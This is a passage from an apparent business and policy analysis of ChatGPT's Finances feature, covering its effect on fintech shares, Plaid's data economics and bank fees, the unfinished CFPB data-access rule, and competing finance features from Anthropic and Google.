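Intuit would not solve this by leaving ChatGPT, because OpenAI would still have Finances and Intuit would lose a way to reach ChatGPT's users. Intuit's plan to sell TurboTax through chatbots will make it more dependent on them.

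### How an event study would test the launch

An event study asks whether a share price moved more than the market would lead us to expect when a piece of news came out. It starts with a quiet period before the news, often about 120 trading days, and uses it to estimate how the shares normally respond to the market. The expected return on a given day is then:

expected return = alpha + beta × market return

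Alpha is the shares' average daily drift, and beta is how strongly they respond to the market. A share with a beta of 1.5 usually falls 1.5% when the market falls 1%. The abnormal return is the actual return minus the expected one.

Measuring this launch's effect on a company's shares means adding their abnormal returns for Friday, May 15, and Monday, May 18, the first full trading day after the news, and comparing the total with their usual daily variation. If the abnormal return typically varies by 2% a day, the two-day total varies by about 2.8%, so it would have to exceed roughly 5.5% in either direction to stand out.

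For example, SoFi's shares fell 3.06% on May 19 while the S&P 500 fell 0.67%, according to finanzen.at's *Stock Market Today, May 19* (2026). With an assumed beta of 1.5 and no drift, SoFi should have fallen about 1%, so its abnormal return was about −2.1%. That is well within the normal range for a share that varies by 2% a day. May 19 is also a day too late to test the launch's effect, and the report attributed the fall to worries about inflation and high bond yields.

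Measuring the launch's effect on share prices would require daily closing prices for Intuit, SoFi, Robinhood, NerdWallet, LendingTree and Rocket Companies over several months. News reports give only scattered prices for these companies, and none for some of them near the key dates. That is too little data to measure an effect in May or after the June and October expansions.

The few Intuit share prices available from around October show no collapse. The shares rose 3.3% early on the first trading day after free users began getting Finances, and by mid-October they were 16% above their October 2 close. Many other things moved software shares in those two weeks, so these gains don't show that the expansion was harmless.

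Even with complete prices, the test could easily miss an effect at Intuit. Credit Karma should bring in about 12% of Intuit's revenue this fiscal year. If it makes up a similar share of Intuit's value, and the launch led investors to value it 10% lower, Intuit's shares would have fallen by only 1.2%. They fell 3% in the hours before the August results without any major announcement, according to 24/7 Wall St.'s *Intuit Slides 3% Ahead of Earnings as Sentiment Softens* (2026). An effect at Rocket Companies would be even harder to see, because subscriptions are a small part of its business.

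Shares of NerdWallet and LendingTree should react most, because both companies depend on fees that ChatGPT's advice could take away. SoFi and Robinhood shares should react less, because Finances can't lend money or make trades. Mehta noted that users can even link their Robinhood accounts. If all six had fallen by similar amounts, the cause would more likely be something that affected financial or technology shares in general.

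Testing six companies at each of three stages of the rollout means running 18 tests. At the usual 5% threshold, about one would look significant by chance, so a headline about that one company would be misleading.

An event study also measures only how prices respond to unexpected news. If investors already expected OpenAI to offer Finances to everyone, the October expansion would barely have moved share prices, even if it eventually took a lot of business from fintech companies.

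Anthropic's launch of Claude Personal Finance on November 5 is even harder to study, because the Nasdaq Composite fell 5.5% that day, as The Next Web reported. We would expect shares with a beta of 1 to fall 5.5%, and shares with a beta of 1.5 to fall about 8.3%. An error in estimating beta could therefore create or hide an effect of more than two percentage points. Even a large fall in a budgeting or lending company's shares that day would be weak evidence that the launch affected them.

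### Analysts' views of Intuit

Analysts had become more cautious about Intuit before the launch. MarketBeat reported that in April UBS cut its price target, the price it expects the shares to reach in about a year, from $725 to $440 and rated the shares neutral. The average target among analysts was still $636.10.

Keith Weiss of Morgan Stanley was more positive after the May results. Weiss had hoped TurboTax Live would do better, but thought the shares were cheap for a company whose earnings could keep growing by at least 15% a year. Weiss also expected good news in the following months. The shares recovered from about $320 just after the results to almost $359 in late August, then fell to $281 by early October.

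Librarian Capital also argued against panic in November, although its headline said that AI was coming for Credit Karma. It noted that QuickBooks, Intuit's accounting software, was doing fine and that Intuit's shares cost only about 12 times yearly earnings. A price that low makes sense if profits are about to stop growing. The shares could be a bargain if QuickBooks keeps growing, even if Credit Karma shrinks.

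Analysts' optimism has been a poor guide to Intuit's shares. Wall Street overwhelmingly recommended them in April at about $350, and anyone who bought then had lost about 8% by November 17, before the Credit Karma forecast was cut. An undated Google summary, from when the shares cost $282.78, lists 13 analysts who recommended buying, nine who were neutral and two who recommended selling. Their price targets ranged from $290 to $550 and averaged $378.50, so even the most pessimistic expected a small gain.

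## What did Plaid gain, and what does it risk?

Plaid gained OpenAI as a customer, and more than 200 million people a month ask ChatGPT about money. Plaid is paid for supplying data to both ChatGPT and budgeting apps, whereas Intuit loses revenue if people get their card recommendations from ChatGPT. Plaid's main risks are that a few AI companies could force down its prices and that banks are starting to charge for data they used to supply for free.

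### How data gets from a bank to ChatGPT

To link a Chase account to ChatGPT, a user signs in with Chase, which then lets Plaid fetch the data and pass it to OpenAI. The Congressional Research Service's *Access to Consumer Financial Data* describes the same route for US financial apps in general. Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI, Plaid to Bring Tailored Financial Guidance to Masses* (2026) reports that most US consumers have linked a bank account to a fintech company through Plaid, so many ChatGPT users had probably seen Plaid's login screens before.

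Plaid also interprets the data. A bank might record a coffee as a string of abbreviations and store numbers, and a deposit could be a salary, a refund or a transfer from a friend. Plaid has trained an AI model to classify these entries, using transactions from across its network with identifying details removed. *What ChatGPT’s new experience signals for digital finance* (Robinson, 2026), written by Plaid's chief technology officer, reports that the model classifies income 48% more accurately. *Everything We Announced at Plaid Effects 2026* (Glenbrook, 2026) reports a 13% improvement in categorizing transactions.

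Plaid doesn't explain what "48% more accurately" means. If the share of correct classifications rose by 48%, it was at most about 68% before, since a higher share would have risen past 100%. If errors fell by 48%, an error rate of 10% would now be 5.2%. Mistakes about income can do more damage than mistakes about a single purchase. If ChatGPT mistook a $2,000 transfer from savings for pay, it could suggest a budget the user can't afford.

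Plaid offers the model to every developer, so it doesn't give ChatGPT an advantage over budgeting apps that use Plaid. But data from those apps' customers may have helped train a model that now makes ChatGPT a better competitor.

### What OpenAI might pay

Plaid's launch statement doesn't give the price or length of its contract with OpenAI. Plaid usually charges by use, and Sacra credits this pricing with attracting young companies such as Venmo and Chime when Yodlee, an older aggregator, sold fixed-fee annual contracts.

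The table shows what OpenAI would pay if each person linked three bank logins. It uses the 30 cents a month assumed earlier for a budgeting app and a lower price of 10 cents, since large customers get discounts. The percentages compare each amount with Plaid's 2025 revenue.

| People who link accounts | Yearly cost at 30 cents per login | Yearly cost at 10 cents per login |
|---|---|---|
| 1 million | $10.8 million (2%) | $3.6 million (0.7%) |
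| 10 million | $108 million (20%) | $36 million (7%) |

At prices like these, the October rollout to free users could matter far more to Plaid than the May launch did. If OpenAI negotiated a flat yearly fee instead, the additional users would bring Plaid more work but no extra revenue.

### Plaid's finances and its other AI customers

Plaid was growing quickly before OpenAI released Finances. Sacra estimates that its annual recurring revenue reached $546 million in 2025, up 40% from 2024. Plaid put the figure above $500 million in the fourth quarter and said it had added about 1,800 business customers during the year, according to AllMind AI's *Plaid’s CFO sees AI usage taking off internally*. It was also profitable in 2025 before interest, taxes and some other costs.

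Investors valued Plaid at $13.4 billion in 2021 and $6.1 billion in April 2025. A sale of employees' shares in February 2026 valued it at $8 billion, 40% below the peak. That sale was three months before the launch, so the $8 billion doesn't measure what OpenAI's business is worth to Plaid, although investors may have expected deals of this kind.

According to Stock Analysis, Bloomberg later reported that Plaid was considering a US stock market listing and had held early talks with banks. A listed company has to report its revenue from any customer that accounts for 10% or more of the total, though it doesn't always have to name the customer. A listing could therefore give the first reliable indication of how much Plaid depends on OpenAI.

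Other AI companies have also chosen Plaid. Perplexity did so before OpenAI did, and Anthropic followed with Claude in November. Sierra, which makes AI customer service agents for other businesses, uses Plaid in loan applications. A borrower whose credit score was too low to qualify used to wait for a loan officer to check their income and spending. Sierra's agent can now ask for access to the borrower's bank account during the chat, review the cash flow and continue the application, according to PYMNTS's *Plaid Gives Sierra’s AI Agents Live Access to Bank Accounts* (2026). Sierra is taking the same approach to insurance claims and fraud cases.

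A loan applicant may need only one check, while a ChatGPT user needs a connection that stays up to date for months. But a lender might pay more for that check than OpenAI pays for a year of updates, because the check could help it earn thousands of dollars in interest or avoid a bad loan. Revenue from Plaid's newer products, including underwriting, fraud prevention and payments, more than doubled in 2025, so Sierra's customers would add to an already fast-growing business.

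### Supplying ChatGPT and its competitors

Plaid earns the most from a person who uses both ChatGPT and a budgeting app. Suppose someone has linked five logins to Monarch, which pays Plaid 30 cents a month for each, and then links the same five to ChatGPT at 10 cents each. Plaid's monthly income from that person rises from $1.50 to $2.00. If the person then cancels Monarch, it drops to 50 cents.

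On these assumptions, each Monarch customer who switched would cost Plaid $1 a month. Plaid could make up for that with two new ChatGPT users with five logins each, which shouldn't be difficult. By the counts given earlier, Monarch and Copilot Money had a combined total of a little over 600,000 subscribers. If all of them switched, Plaid would lose about $7 million a year, or 1.3% of its 2025 revenue. Plaid therefore has little financial reason to protect budgeting apps from ChatGPT.

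Depending on a few large customers is a bigger risk for Plaid. Jon Hacunda, an analyst at JPMorgan, named customer concentration as a risk to its growth in 2025, along with bank fees and competition, according to PYMNTS's *JPMorgan Adds Plaid to Growing Roster of Private Company Research*. Growth in Plaid's core business slowed to 12% when its consumer fintech customers shrank or grew more slowly between 2021 and 2023, according to Asplund's *Plaid at $546M ARR growing 40% YoY* (2026).

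If OpenAI supplied a fifth of Plaid's revenue and negotiated a 50% discount, Plaid would lose a tenth of its revenue even if it kept every user. To get a lower price, OpenAI could threaten to use MX or Finicity, as some budgeting apps already do alongside Plaid, or to make its own agreements with the biggest banks. But ChatGPT users would probably have to link their accounts again, and some wouldn't bother, while Claude's connections would keep working. The threat will be weaker once millions of people have linked accounts, so OpenAI probably had its best chance to bargain before the launch.

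### What JPMorgan Chase charges for data

Banks used to give aggregators data for free. In July 2025, JPMorgan Chase, the largest US bank, sent them price lists with charges totaling hundreds of millions of dollars, according to Bloomberg Government's *JPMorgan Tells Fintechs to Pay Up for Customer Data Access* (2025). The prices depended on how a company used the data and were higher for payments.

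JPMorgan complained about the volume of requests for its customers' data. Aggregators made 1.89 billion requests in June 2025, and customers had initiated only 13% of them, according to a leaked memo described in Doctor of Credit's *JPMorgan Chase To Set Charging Fintechs For API Calls*. Plaid made 1.09 billion of the requests, or 58%. Many of the requests that customers don't initiate are still useful to them, since a budgeting app can't warn about an overspent category unless it checks for new transactions while closed. The memo says others were made to improve fintech companies' products or to collect data for sale.

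Plaid agreed in September 2025 to pay JPMorgan for access to customer data. By November, JPMorgan had similar agreements with Yodlee, Morningstar and Akoya, and the four companies together make more than 95% of the requests for that data, according to Payment Expert's *JPMorgan Chase to charge fintechs for customer data access* (2025).

Reports differ widely on how much Plaid will pay JPMorgan for customer data. EMARKETER's *How JPMorgan's 'open banking' fees are playing out* repeats CNBC's estimate that Plaid could pay up to $300 million a year, which would be more than half its 2025 revenue. But American Banker's *JPMorganChase reaches deal to charge Plaid for customer data* cites people familiar with the deal who put the fees at fractions of a cent per request. At its June 2025 pace, Plaid would make about 13 billion requests a year, so a $300 million bill would mean about 2.3 cents per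 request. At half a cent per request, Plaid would pay about $65 million a year, and at a tenth of a cent, about $13 million.

The lower figures are more plausible because the aggregators negotiated JPMorgan's prices down. Plaid also said the agreement would not change its customers' contracts or prices, according to PYMNTS's *Plaid and JPMorgan Reach Customer Data Sharing Agreement*, and it could hardly have absorbed a $300 million bill itself.

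Absorbing JPMorgan's fees could make Plaid lose money on its busiest connections, because it charges apps a monthly price for each linked login but pays JPMorgan for each request. At half a cent per request, a Chase login that Plaid updates once a day costs it 15 cents a month. Four updates a day cost 60 cents a month, twice the assumed price of 30 cents for a budgeting app and six times the assumed 10 cents for OpenAI. Plaid could avoid those losses by updating the connections less often or raising its prices.

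Fees seem to make companies more careful. According to Payments Dive, JPMorgan executive Prochaska said companies had begun to ask whether they needed to request data so often. Prochaska also argued that some aggregators had been collecting as much as 50% more customer information than fintech companies needed.

Fintech trade groups attacked the agreement. The Financial Technology Association, which includes Plaid, said the deal showed that the largest banks could set "a new market floor", according to Bloomberg Government's *JPMorgan-Plaid Data Fee Deal Shifts Open Banking Battlefield*. If other big banks charged the same half cent, Plaid's costs would rise with every account a ChatGPT user linked, not only those at Chase. JPMorgan is an investor in Plaid, so it has some reason not to set fees that would ruin the company.

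### A small app's bill and OpenAI's

With a per-request fee, each update costs the same whether the data goes to ChatGPT or to a small app. The table shows how much a household with two bank logins would cost an app. It assumes that both banks charge half a cent per request, Plaid passes on the full fee, and each update takes one request.

| How often the data updates | Yearly fee per household | Share of a $99.99 subscription | Yearly fee for 10 million ChatGPT households |
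|---|---|---|---|
| Four times a day | $14.60 | 15% | $146 million |
| Once a day | $3.65 | 4% | $37 million |
| Once a week | $0.52 | 0.5% | $5 million |

OpenAI's total bill would be much larger, but unlike a small app, it could negotiate a discount or treat the cost as part of running ChatGPT. Before the aggregators negotiated, one fintech company estimated that access to JPMorgan's data would cost more than all the revenue it had earned in 10 years, according to Fortune (2025). The prices first proposed may have threatened its survival, but a charge of a fraction of a cent is much less likely to close a company that updates accounts once a day.

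OpenAI may also be able to cut data requests more easily than budgeting apps can. If someone asks ChatGPT about their spending twice a month, it could fetch new data only then. An app that promises up-to-date budgets and alerts has to check much more often. Fees per request would therefore add the most to the cost of the features that still set budgeting apps apart from Finances.

### The unfinished federal rule

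The United States has a rule that would ban most of these fees, but the government can't enforce it. Section 1033 of the 2010 Dodd-Frank Act gives people a right to their own financial data. In October 2024, the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau (CFPB) completed the rule, which required banks to share that data for free with companies their customers authorized.

Trade groups sued the same day. In October 2025, a federal court in Kentucky barred the CFPB from enforcing the rule while the agency reconsidered it, according to Bloom Credit's *Where Section 1033 Actually Stands*. The largest banks had been due to comply by April 1, 2026. Many banks kept signing data-sharing agreements with Plaid and other aggregators anyway, according to American Banker's *On the day of a would-be deadline, open banking is in flux*.

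The CFPB had reopened the rule in August 2025. Its notice, *Personal Financial Data Rights Reconsideration* (2025), asked whether banks should be able to recover the cost of supplying data, and who counts as a "representative" that can request it for a customer. The second question could matter more to Plaid, because a fee would raise its costs, but a definition that left out aggregators or AI companies could remove their legal right to the data.

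On August 6, 2026, the CFPB sent a new proposal to the White House for review. The review was still under way in October, and the usual 90-day limit passed in early November. The public typically gets 60 days to comment on a rule of this size, so even a proposal published in early December would stay open for comment until February 2027.

The text is not public, but the CFPB was considering letting banks charge once they had answered a certain number of requests free, according to PYMNTS's *CFPB Open Banking Rewrite Could Put Data-Access Fees at Center*. The effect would depend on how the CFPB counted free requests:

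- If each bank customer had an allowance, an app that updated accounts once a day might pay nothing, whether it was large or small.
- If each app had one, small apps would benefit most and OpenAI would pay for nearly all its requests.
- If each aggregator had one, small apps that use Plaid would get almost no benefit. At its June 2025 rate, Plaid would use up a million free requests at JPMorgan in about 40 minutes.

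Experts expect more lawsuits, from either banks or fintech companies depending on the details of the fees, according to *CFPB's open-banking plan likely to ignite new legal battle* (Berry, 2026). Two matching bills in New York would ban the fees for institutions that serve the state's residents, with penalties of up to $10,000 per violation, but both were still in committee in October.

Beyond fees, the rule includes duties to build data connections and protect customers' information, which *CFPB Sends New Section 1033 Open Banking Proposal to OIRA for Review* (Consumer Finance Monitor, 2026) expects to survive in some form. Even the 2024 rule would not have guaranteed access to the brokerage accounts that ChatGPT displays in Finances, because it started with credit cards and accounts such as checking and savings.

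Until a new rule takes effect, a bank could limit how often Plaid updates an account, or refuse to supply data to AI chatbots, without breaking an enforceable CFPB rule. But either step could annoy customers who use those services, and the bank's agreement with Plaid might not allow it.

### How banks reacted

Bank of America warned customers not to share their banking passwords with AI assistants (Keverenge, 2026, *Anthropic rolls out Claude Personal Finance with spending analysis and bill tracking*). Linking an account through Plaid doesn't give the chatbot the password, because the customer signs in with the bank. Typing a password into a chat lets the assistant, and anyone who later reads the chat, sign in as the customer and perhaps move money. Plaid's access is read-only, and a customer can end it in the Plaid Portal without changing the password. The warning applies more directly to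 agents that sign in to websites for a user, such as ChatGPT Work.

Some banks and credit unions still rely on an older method in which customers give their password to an aggregator such as Plaid, which uses it to sign in and copy their data. ChatGPT doesn't receive the password. Bloom Credit, which sells data-sharing software to banks, advises them to stop relying on this method.

SouthState, a bank that also advises other banks, was more worried about losing its relationship with customers. Two weeks after the launch, it warned that banks could become mere suppliers of data while people went to an AI company for advice. A customer who asks ChatGPT where to keep $20,000 in savings might never see an offer from their own bank.

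SouthState also tested the new finance tools from OpenAI and Anthropic and found that about 15% of the data or insights they produced were inaccurate or incomplete. In some cases, ChatGPT made up transactions. SouthState doesn't say how many results it checked, and it has an interest in persuading banks that they can compete, so 15% is a rough figure. But invented transactions are more serious than wrong categories, because the user can't correct them by relabeling a purchase.

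SouthState advised banks to build tools that watch accounts in the background instead of waiting for questions, and to concentrate on lending and moving money. This would use banks' ability to act on accounts, which Plaid's read-only data can't give ChatGPT. For example, if someone steals a customer's card, the bank can block the next payment, while ChatGPT can only point out the theft after it receives the transaction.

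## How does the feature fit OpenAI's plans in consumer finance?

OpenAI wants ChatGPT to help people apply for credit cards and book tax experts, as well as explain their finances. So far it has shipped the parts of Finances that read and explain data. The Intuit link that was supposed to add applications and bookings has not appeared. Analysts disagree about whether OpenAI mainly wants budgeting apps' customers, banks' customers, the loyalty of its own subscribers or business from partners. Anthropic and Google announced similar features in November, so OpenAI will probably face competition.

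### From Roi to Finances

OpenAI was hiring from personal finance startups at least seven months before it released Finances. On October 3, 2025, Sujith Vishwajith, the chief executive of Roi, announced that OpenAI had acquired the company, according to The Paypers. Roi's app tracked stocks, crypto, real estate and other assets in one place and gave advice about them by chat. Vishwajith was the only one of Roi's four staff members to join OpenAI, and Roi closed the app on October 15.

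Vishwajith expected to build a personalized financial product at OpenAI. But TeckNexus, a technology trade site, thought the hire was less about finance than about making all of OpenAI's consumer products more personal. FinTech Global's *OpenAI acquires Roi to boost personalised AI finance* (2025) also attributed OpenAI's interest to Vishwajith's expertise and Roi's personalization technology. The hire could have served either purpose, but OpenAI's next purchase showed a much clearer interest in finance.

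OpenAI acquired the AI finance startup Hiro in April 2026. Hiro's users entered their salary, debts and monthly expenses, and the software calculated the outcomes of different choices. Hiro called it a "personal AI CFO" and said it had helped customers manage more than $1 billion in assets, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI acquires AI finance startup Hiro*. SiliconANGLE's *OpenAI acquires AI financial planning startup Hiro Finance* (2026) reported that Hiro's investors included Ribbit and General Catalyst.

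OpenAI seems to have wanted Hiro's staff much more than its customers. All of the startup's roughly 10 employees were to join OpenAI, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI acquires Hiro, an AI personal finance startup*. They included the founder, Ethan Bloch, who had sold his earlier company, the automatic savings app Digit, for more than $200 million. Hiro planned to delete its users' data by May 13, two days before OpenAI launched Finances.

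iAfrica reported that OpenAI said the Hiro team's expertise was useful for the launch but did not say whether the team had built the whole feature. It seems unlikely that the team did, since the launch came only about a month after the purchase of Hiro. In that time OpenAI would also have had to connect ChatGPT to Plaid and have finance professionals test the answers.

| Date | Step | Has it shipped? |
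|---|---|---|
| October 2025 | OpenAI hires Roi's chief executive | Roi's app closed |
| April 2026 | OpenAI buys Hiro | Hiro's app closed |
| May 15, 2026 | Account linking through Plaid | Yes |
| September 21, 2026 | Credit reports and scores from Experian | Yes |
| October 2, 2026 | Finances for Free and Go users | Yes, in the United States |
| Promised in May 2026 | Account linking through Intuit | No sign of it by November |
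| Promised in May 2026 | Card applications, tax estimates and tax experts, through Intuit | Only in Intuit's separate apps |

PYMNTS's *OpenAI Taps Plaid to Connect Bank Accounts* reports that users would get the card applications, tax estimates and expert sessions once Intuit support was live. Until then, someone who sells shares at a $5,000 profit can look at the brokerage account in Finances, but has to open the TurboTax app and log in to Intuit for its tax estimate.

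### How Finances could earn money

OpenAI doesn't charge separately for Finances, but it could cover the feature's costs by keeping subscribers who would otherwise cancel, selling advertising, or taking a share of the commission when a user takes out a credit card.

The table shows how much of each OpenAI would need every month to cover Plaid's charges for 1,000 people, at the same two possible prices as before. It assumes that each person links three bank logins, advertisers pay $5 a click, and OpenAI gets half of a $200 commission on each card. It leaves out the cost of Experian's data and of running the AI model.

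| Source of income | Needed at 30 cents per login | Needed at 10 cents per login |
|---|---|---|
| Plus subscribers who would otherwise have left | 45 | 15 |
| Clicks on ads | 180 | 60 |
| Approved credit cards | 9 | 3 |

Nine cards a month for every 1,000 people would mean 108 approvals a year, so about one user in nine would have to get a card through ChatGPT annually. At the lower price, one in 28 would be enough. OpenAI would probably need some mix of these sources.

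Linked accounts could make advertising more valuable. A lender would presumably pay more to reach someone with a $3,000 card balance than someone who had just asked what a credit card was. Ridhi Shetty of the Center for Democracy and Technology said OpenAI's announcement didn't address whether it might use the financial data for advertising, "despite the obvious incentives to do so," according to The Record's *Experts warn of privacy risks*. But such ads could also lead people to disconnect their accounts, and OpenAI would then lose the data that made the ads valuable.

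Commissions would create a different conflict of interest. Suppose one card would save a user $150 a year and pays OpenAI no commission, while another would save the user $100 a year and pays OpenAI a $100 commission. OpenAI would earn more by recommending the worse card. Credit Karma already faces this problem, but ChatGPT's users may not expect it from a general chatbot.

In India, Google launched a chat assistant for spending questions alongside a credit card made with SBI Card, according to The Paypers. A company with its own branded card can earn money each time a customer uses it, instead of once when they sign up. OpenAI's stated plan to help users apply for other companies' cards is more modest.

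OpenAI also sells to financial firms. Fortune (2026) reported that in September OpenAI introduced a version of ChatGPT for them, developed with Morgan Stanley and the investment advisory firm Evercore. This version is separate from Finances, and a bank needs OpenAI's approval and an enterprise account to use it. But selling to financial firms gives OpenAI a reason to be careful about offering its own loans or savings accounts, because it would then compete with its customers.

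### Is OpenAI trying to absorb budgeting apps?

Beliūnas, who writes a fintech newsletter, called Finances a bid to "kill the fintech app economy," arguing that the fastest way to destroy a type of software is to make it a feature of something everyone already uses. Beliūnas also saw Finances as part of a race to build a super app, one app that people use for many everyday tasks, and argued that the company that knows a person's financial situation has the customer relationship that competitors will find hardest to break.

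For Beliūnas to be right, budgeting apps would have to lose enough customers to close or shrink, and OpenAI would have to hold something its competitors couldn't easily get. The first hadn't happened at Monarch, which was still growing quickly in September, though free ChatGPT users didn't have Finances yet. The second looks doubtful. A user can have Plaid send the same bank records to Claude or Gemini. OpenAI does hold the user's corrections, financial memories and past conversations, but someone with five financial memories could copy them from the Finances page into another chatbot in a few minutes. A long history of corrected transactions would be harder to move.

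### Are banks losing their customers' attention?

EMARKETER's *OpenAI hires a startup's staff to advance its personal finance capabilities* treated the Hiro purchase as a warning to banks. AI tools were starting to track debts and net worth from linked accounts, which had been a strength of banks and connected fintech companies. EMARKETER argued that banks' newest features are outdated by the time customers get them, and that banks often scatter budgeting tools and alerts across separate menus. It expected banks to fall further behind and advised them to emphasize access to a real person who can sort out a problem, which chatbots couldn't offer.

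SouthState worried that banks could become mere suppliers of data, and it also saw a threat to the companies that sell software to banks. It suggested that before a bank spends more than $300,000 to install a vendor's product and signs a three-year contract, the bank should ask how soon a general AI model could do the same job.

SouthState's tests give banks some reassurance. Besides the invented transactions, its testers found that the tools sometimes gave advice that ignored their stated goals. After a week, they were tired of having to ask for everything. Someone linked to a child's or an elderly parent's account had to keep telling the AI to leave it out. But SouthState added that this was probably the worst the technology would ever be. SouthState also overstated how many people could use Finances at the time, because it listed Pro at $20 a month, which is the price of Plus.

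OpenAI says ChatGPT can help users think through moving idle cash into a higher-yield account. Banks would lose money if customers did this, because checking deposits that pay no interest are a cheap source of funds. Someone with $20,000 in such an account could earn $800 a year by moving it to one that pays 4%. Newspapers have given the same advice for decades, but ChatGPT can use a customer's actual balance to calculate the gain. The customer still has to open the new account and move the money.

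Neither EMARKETER nor SouthState gives figures for customers or deposits that banks have lost to chatbots. SouthState expected AI companies to stick to analysis and advice in the near term, because letting an agent open accounts or make payments raises difficult problems of authorization and liability. Finances still fits that forecast, but banks would have much more to worry about if OpenAI let it move money.

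### A reason to stay with ChatGPT

TeckNexus argued that AI models are becoming more alike, so companies have to keep customers through their data, their knowledge of each person, and products that people return to. It was writing about Roi, months before Finances came out, but the argument applies well to a dashboard that shows new transactions every day.

If this is OpenAI's aim, people who link an account should use ChatGPT more or cancel less often than they otherwise would have. OpenAI could test this by comparing subscribers who got access early in its gradual rollout with similar ones who had to wait, but its launch announcement and help page don't give figures for such a comparison. Comparing people who have linked an account with those who haven't would be less reliable, because the keenest ChatGPT users are probably the most likely to try Finances.

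From June to October, Plus subscribers who canceled would have lost Finances. Since the free rollout, they can drop to the free plan and keep it, so the feature is a weaker reason to pay $20 a month. It may still stop people from moving to Gemini, and free users who stay can see ads or pay for ChatGPT later. OpenAI is therefore more likely to want Finances to keep people using ChatGPT than to expect the feature alone to sell subscriptions.

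### A sales channel for partners

OpenAI describes the goal as going "from answers to action" with the help of partners. The Next Web wrote that the Intuit partnership, if it reached the scale OpenAI described, would turn ChatGPT from a passive adviser into something closer to a financial services platform. Robinson of Plaid, which sells the data such products need, told developers that there had never been a more exciting time to build financial products. Robinson also cited a finding that more than half of Americans think managing money without AI will soon feel outdated.

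This would work only if partners could offer their services where people ask about money and enough people bought something. Only part of this has happened. Intuit can already reach customers through its own ChatGPT apps, but its services aren't connected to Finances. Experian supplies data to Finances, which is different from selling its own products there.

Experian has taken a more independent approach in the United Kingdom, where Finances isn't available. It shows people their credit score inside ChatGPT without sharing it with the AI model, according to *ChatGPT users in the UK gain their 1250 Experian credit score* (Rijo, 2026). This lets a partner reach ChatGPT's users and keep its data to itself. The drawback for users is that ChatGPT can't use the score in its answers, although it can in the United States.

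Partners don't have to choose OpenAI either. Intuit also offers TurboTax and Credit Karma inside Claude, where Credit Karma members can ask how paying down a card balance might affect their score, connect accounts for an analysis of their spending, or speak to a tax expert through TurboTax. If OpenAI asked for too large a share of Intuit's commissions, Intuit could promote its Claude apps instead. However, ChatGPT has far more users, so Intuit would lose a lot by leaving it.

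### When guidance becomes regulated advice

US law treats advice about investments differently from help with a budget. The Investment Advisers Act of 1940 covers businesses paid to advise people on the value of securities, such as stocks and bonds, or on whether to buy or sell them. A suggestion to spend less on restaurants falls outside the Act, but advice to sell half of a particular stock fund comes much closer to what it covers.

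The Investment Advisers Act makes an exception for genuine newspapers and newsletters. In *Lowe v. SEC* (1985), the Supreme Court applied it to investment newsletters that gave all their readers the same advice. An answer based on someone's own brokerage account looks less like a newsletter, so the account data that makes Finances more useful than ordinary ChatGPT also weakens the argument that its answers are general information. There could also be a dispute over whether OpenAI is paid for the advice it gives free users.

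Mortgage commissions are a riskier source of income for OpenAI than credit card commissions because loans come under different laws. Many states require loan brokers to have a license, and the Real Estate Settlement Procedures Act of 1974 bans fees for referring customers to most mortgage lenders. One of OpenAI's sample questions is about what a user should understand about their credit before applying for a mortgage. ChatGPT can answer it without legal difficulty, but OpenAI could get into legal trouble if it then took a fee for sending the user to a particular lender.

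OpenAI tells users that ChatGPT's answers are for information and planning only. It says it is neither a registered investment adviser nor a broker-dealer, a company that trades securities for customers. It tells users to consult a professional before making decisions with legal, tax or investment consequences. Under OpenAI's terms, if a user sets up an automatic $500 monthly transfer that ChatGPT recommended and their rent payment bounces, the user is responsible.

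This wording protects OpenAI, but how the law would treat the service depends on what the business actually does. A court could also consider what OpenAI promised and whether the mistake came from the bank's data or from ChatGPT. If OpenAI accepted legal responsibility for its guidance, as Era does for paying customers, it would give up some of its current protection.

Anthropic similarly says Claude's finance feature isn't intended to provide investment advice, but it is exploring work with licensed professionals and regulated financial firms, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Opens Claude Personal Finance Beta to U.S. Subscribers* (2026). A licensed partner could take responsibility for advice that a chatbot company doesn't want to give under its own name. Anthropic has set no timetable for such partnerships.

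### Claude and Gemini

Anthropic began releasing Claude Personal Finance on November 5 to U.S. subscribers to its Pro, Max and Ultra plans. Like Finances, it uses Plaid and can't move money. A user can link up to 16 banks and see up to two years of transactions. Claude can compare months, flag duplicate charges and turn the results into charts, calendars and dashboards, according to Keverenge.

Claude has access to less of a person's financial data than ChatGPT does. For investments, loans and credit cards, it can read balances and credit limits but not holdings, trades, interest rates or account terms. This limits its answers to some common questions, such as which credit card to pay down first. Someone who owes $3,000 on a card at 22% and $5,000 on another at 12% would save about $100 more a year by putting an extra $1,000 toward the first card instead of the second. Claude could work this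 out only if they typed in the rates. ChatGPT can sometimes read the rates, though some banks don't share them.

Anthropic's main selling point is trust. It promises no advertising or sponsored recommendations, and it doesn't train its models on chats in the Personal Finance section. Other Claude chats follow the user's privacy settings. People who worry about OpenAI's ads may find this worth paying for, but Claude's lack of a free version will limit how many customers it takes from ChatGPT or budgeting apps.

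Google is the bigger threat to OpenAI because its feature isn't limited to subscribers. In late September, Google started letting some people connect Google Wallet, its app for cards and tickets, to its chatbot Gemini. They could also link financial accounts through Plaid, as Sood (2026) reported in *Gemini can now dig into your Google Wallet to analyze your spending*. Google (2026) announced the feature for all Gemini app users in the United States on November 13, only six weeks after OpenAI began offering Finances to free users.

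| | ChatGPT Finances | Claude Personal Finance | Gemini with Google Wallet |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who can use it in the US | Free and paying users | Paying subscribers | All Gemini app users, with a minimum age of 18 at first |
| How accounts connect | Plaid | Plaid | Plaid |
| What it can see | Transactions, debts, investments and credit reports | Transactions and balances, but no investment holdings | Transactions, plus tickets, loyalty cards and rewards in Wallet |
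| Can it move money? | No | No | No |

Gemini users can type "@Google Wallet" in a chat and ask about recent expenses, recurring charges or savings targets, according to EconoTimes' *Google Adds Wallet Spending Data to Gemini for U.S. Users* (2026). The feature is optional and works on Android phones, iPhones and the web, according to Sood's *Google Wallet now lets Gemini analyze your spending* (2026). Because Gemini can also access other items in Wallet, it might be able to remind someone planning a trip about unused rewards. ChatGPT would have that information only if the user mentioned it.

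Google also starts with almost as many people asking its chatbot about money as OpenAI does, since Gemini was only two percentage points behind ChatGPT in the PYMNTS Intelligence surveys. Such a small lead gives little support to the expectation that OpenAI will take over the whole market.

More competitors may follow. Apple seemed to be testing a Wallet feature called Insights that could eventually connect to accounts and show spending and recurring payments, according to Android Authority's *Google Wallet desperately needs this feature Apple Wallet just added*. The feature wasn't working at the time of the report.

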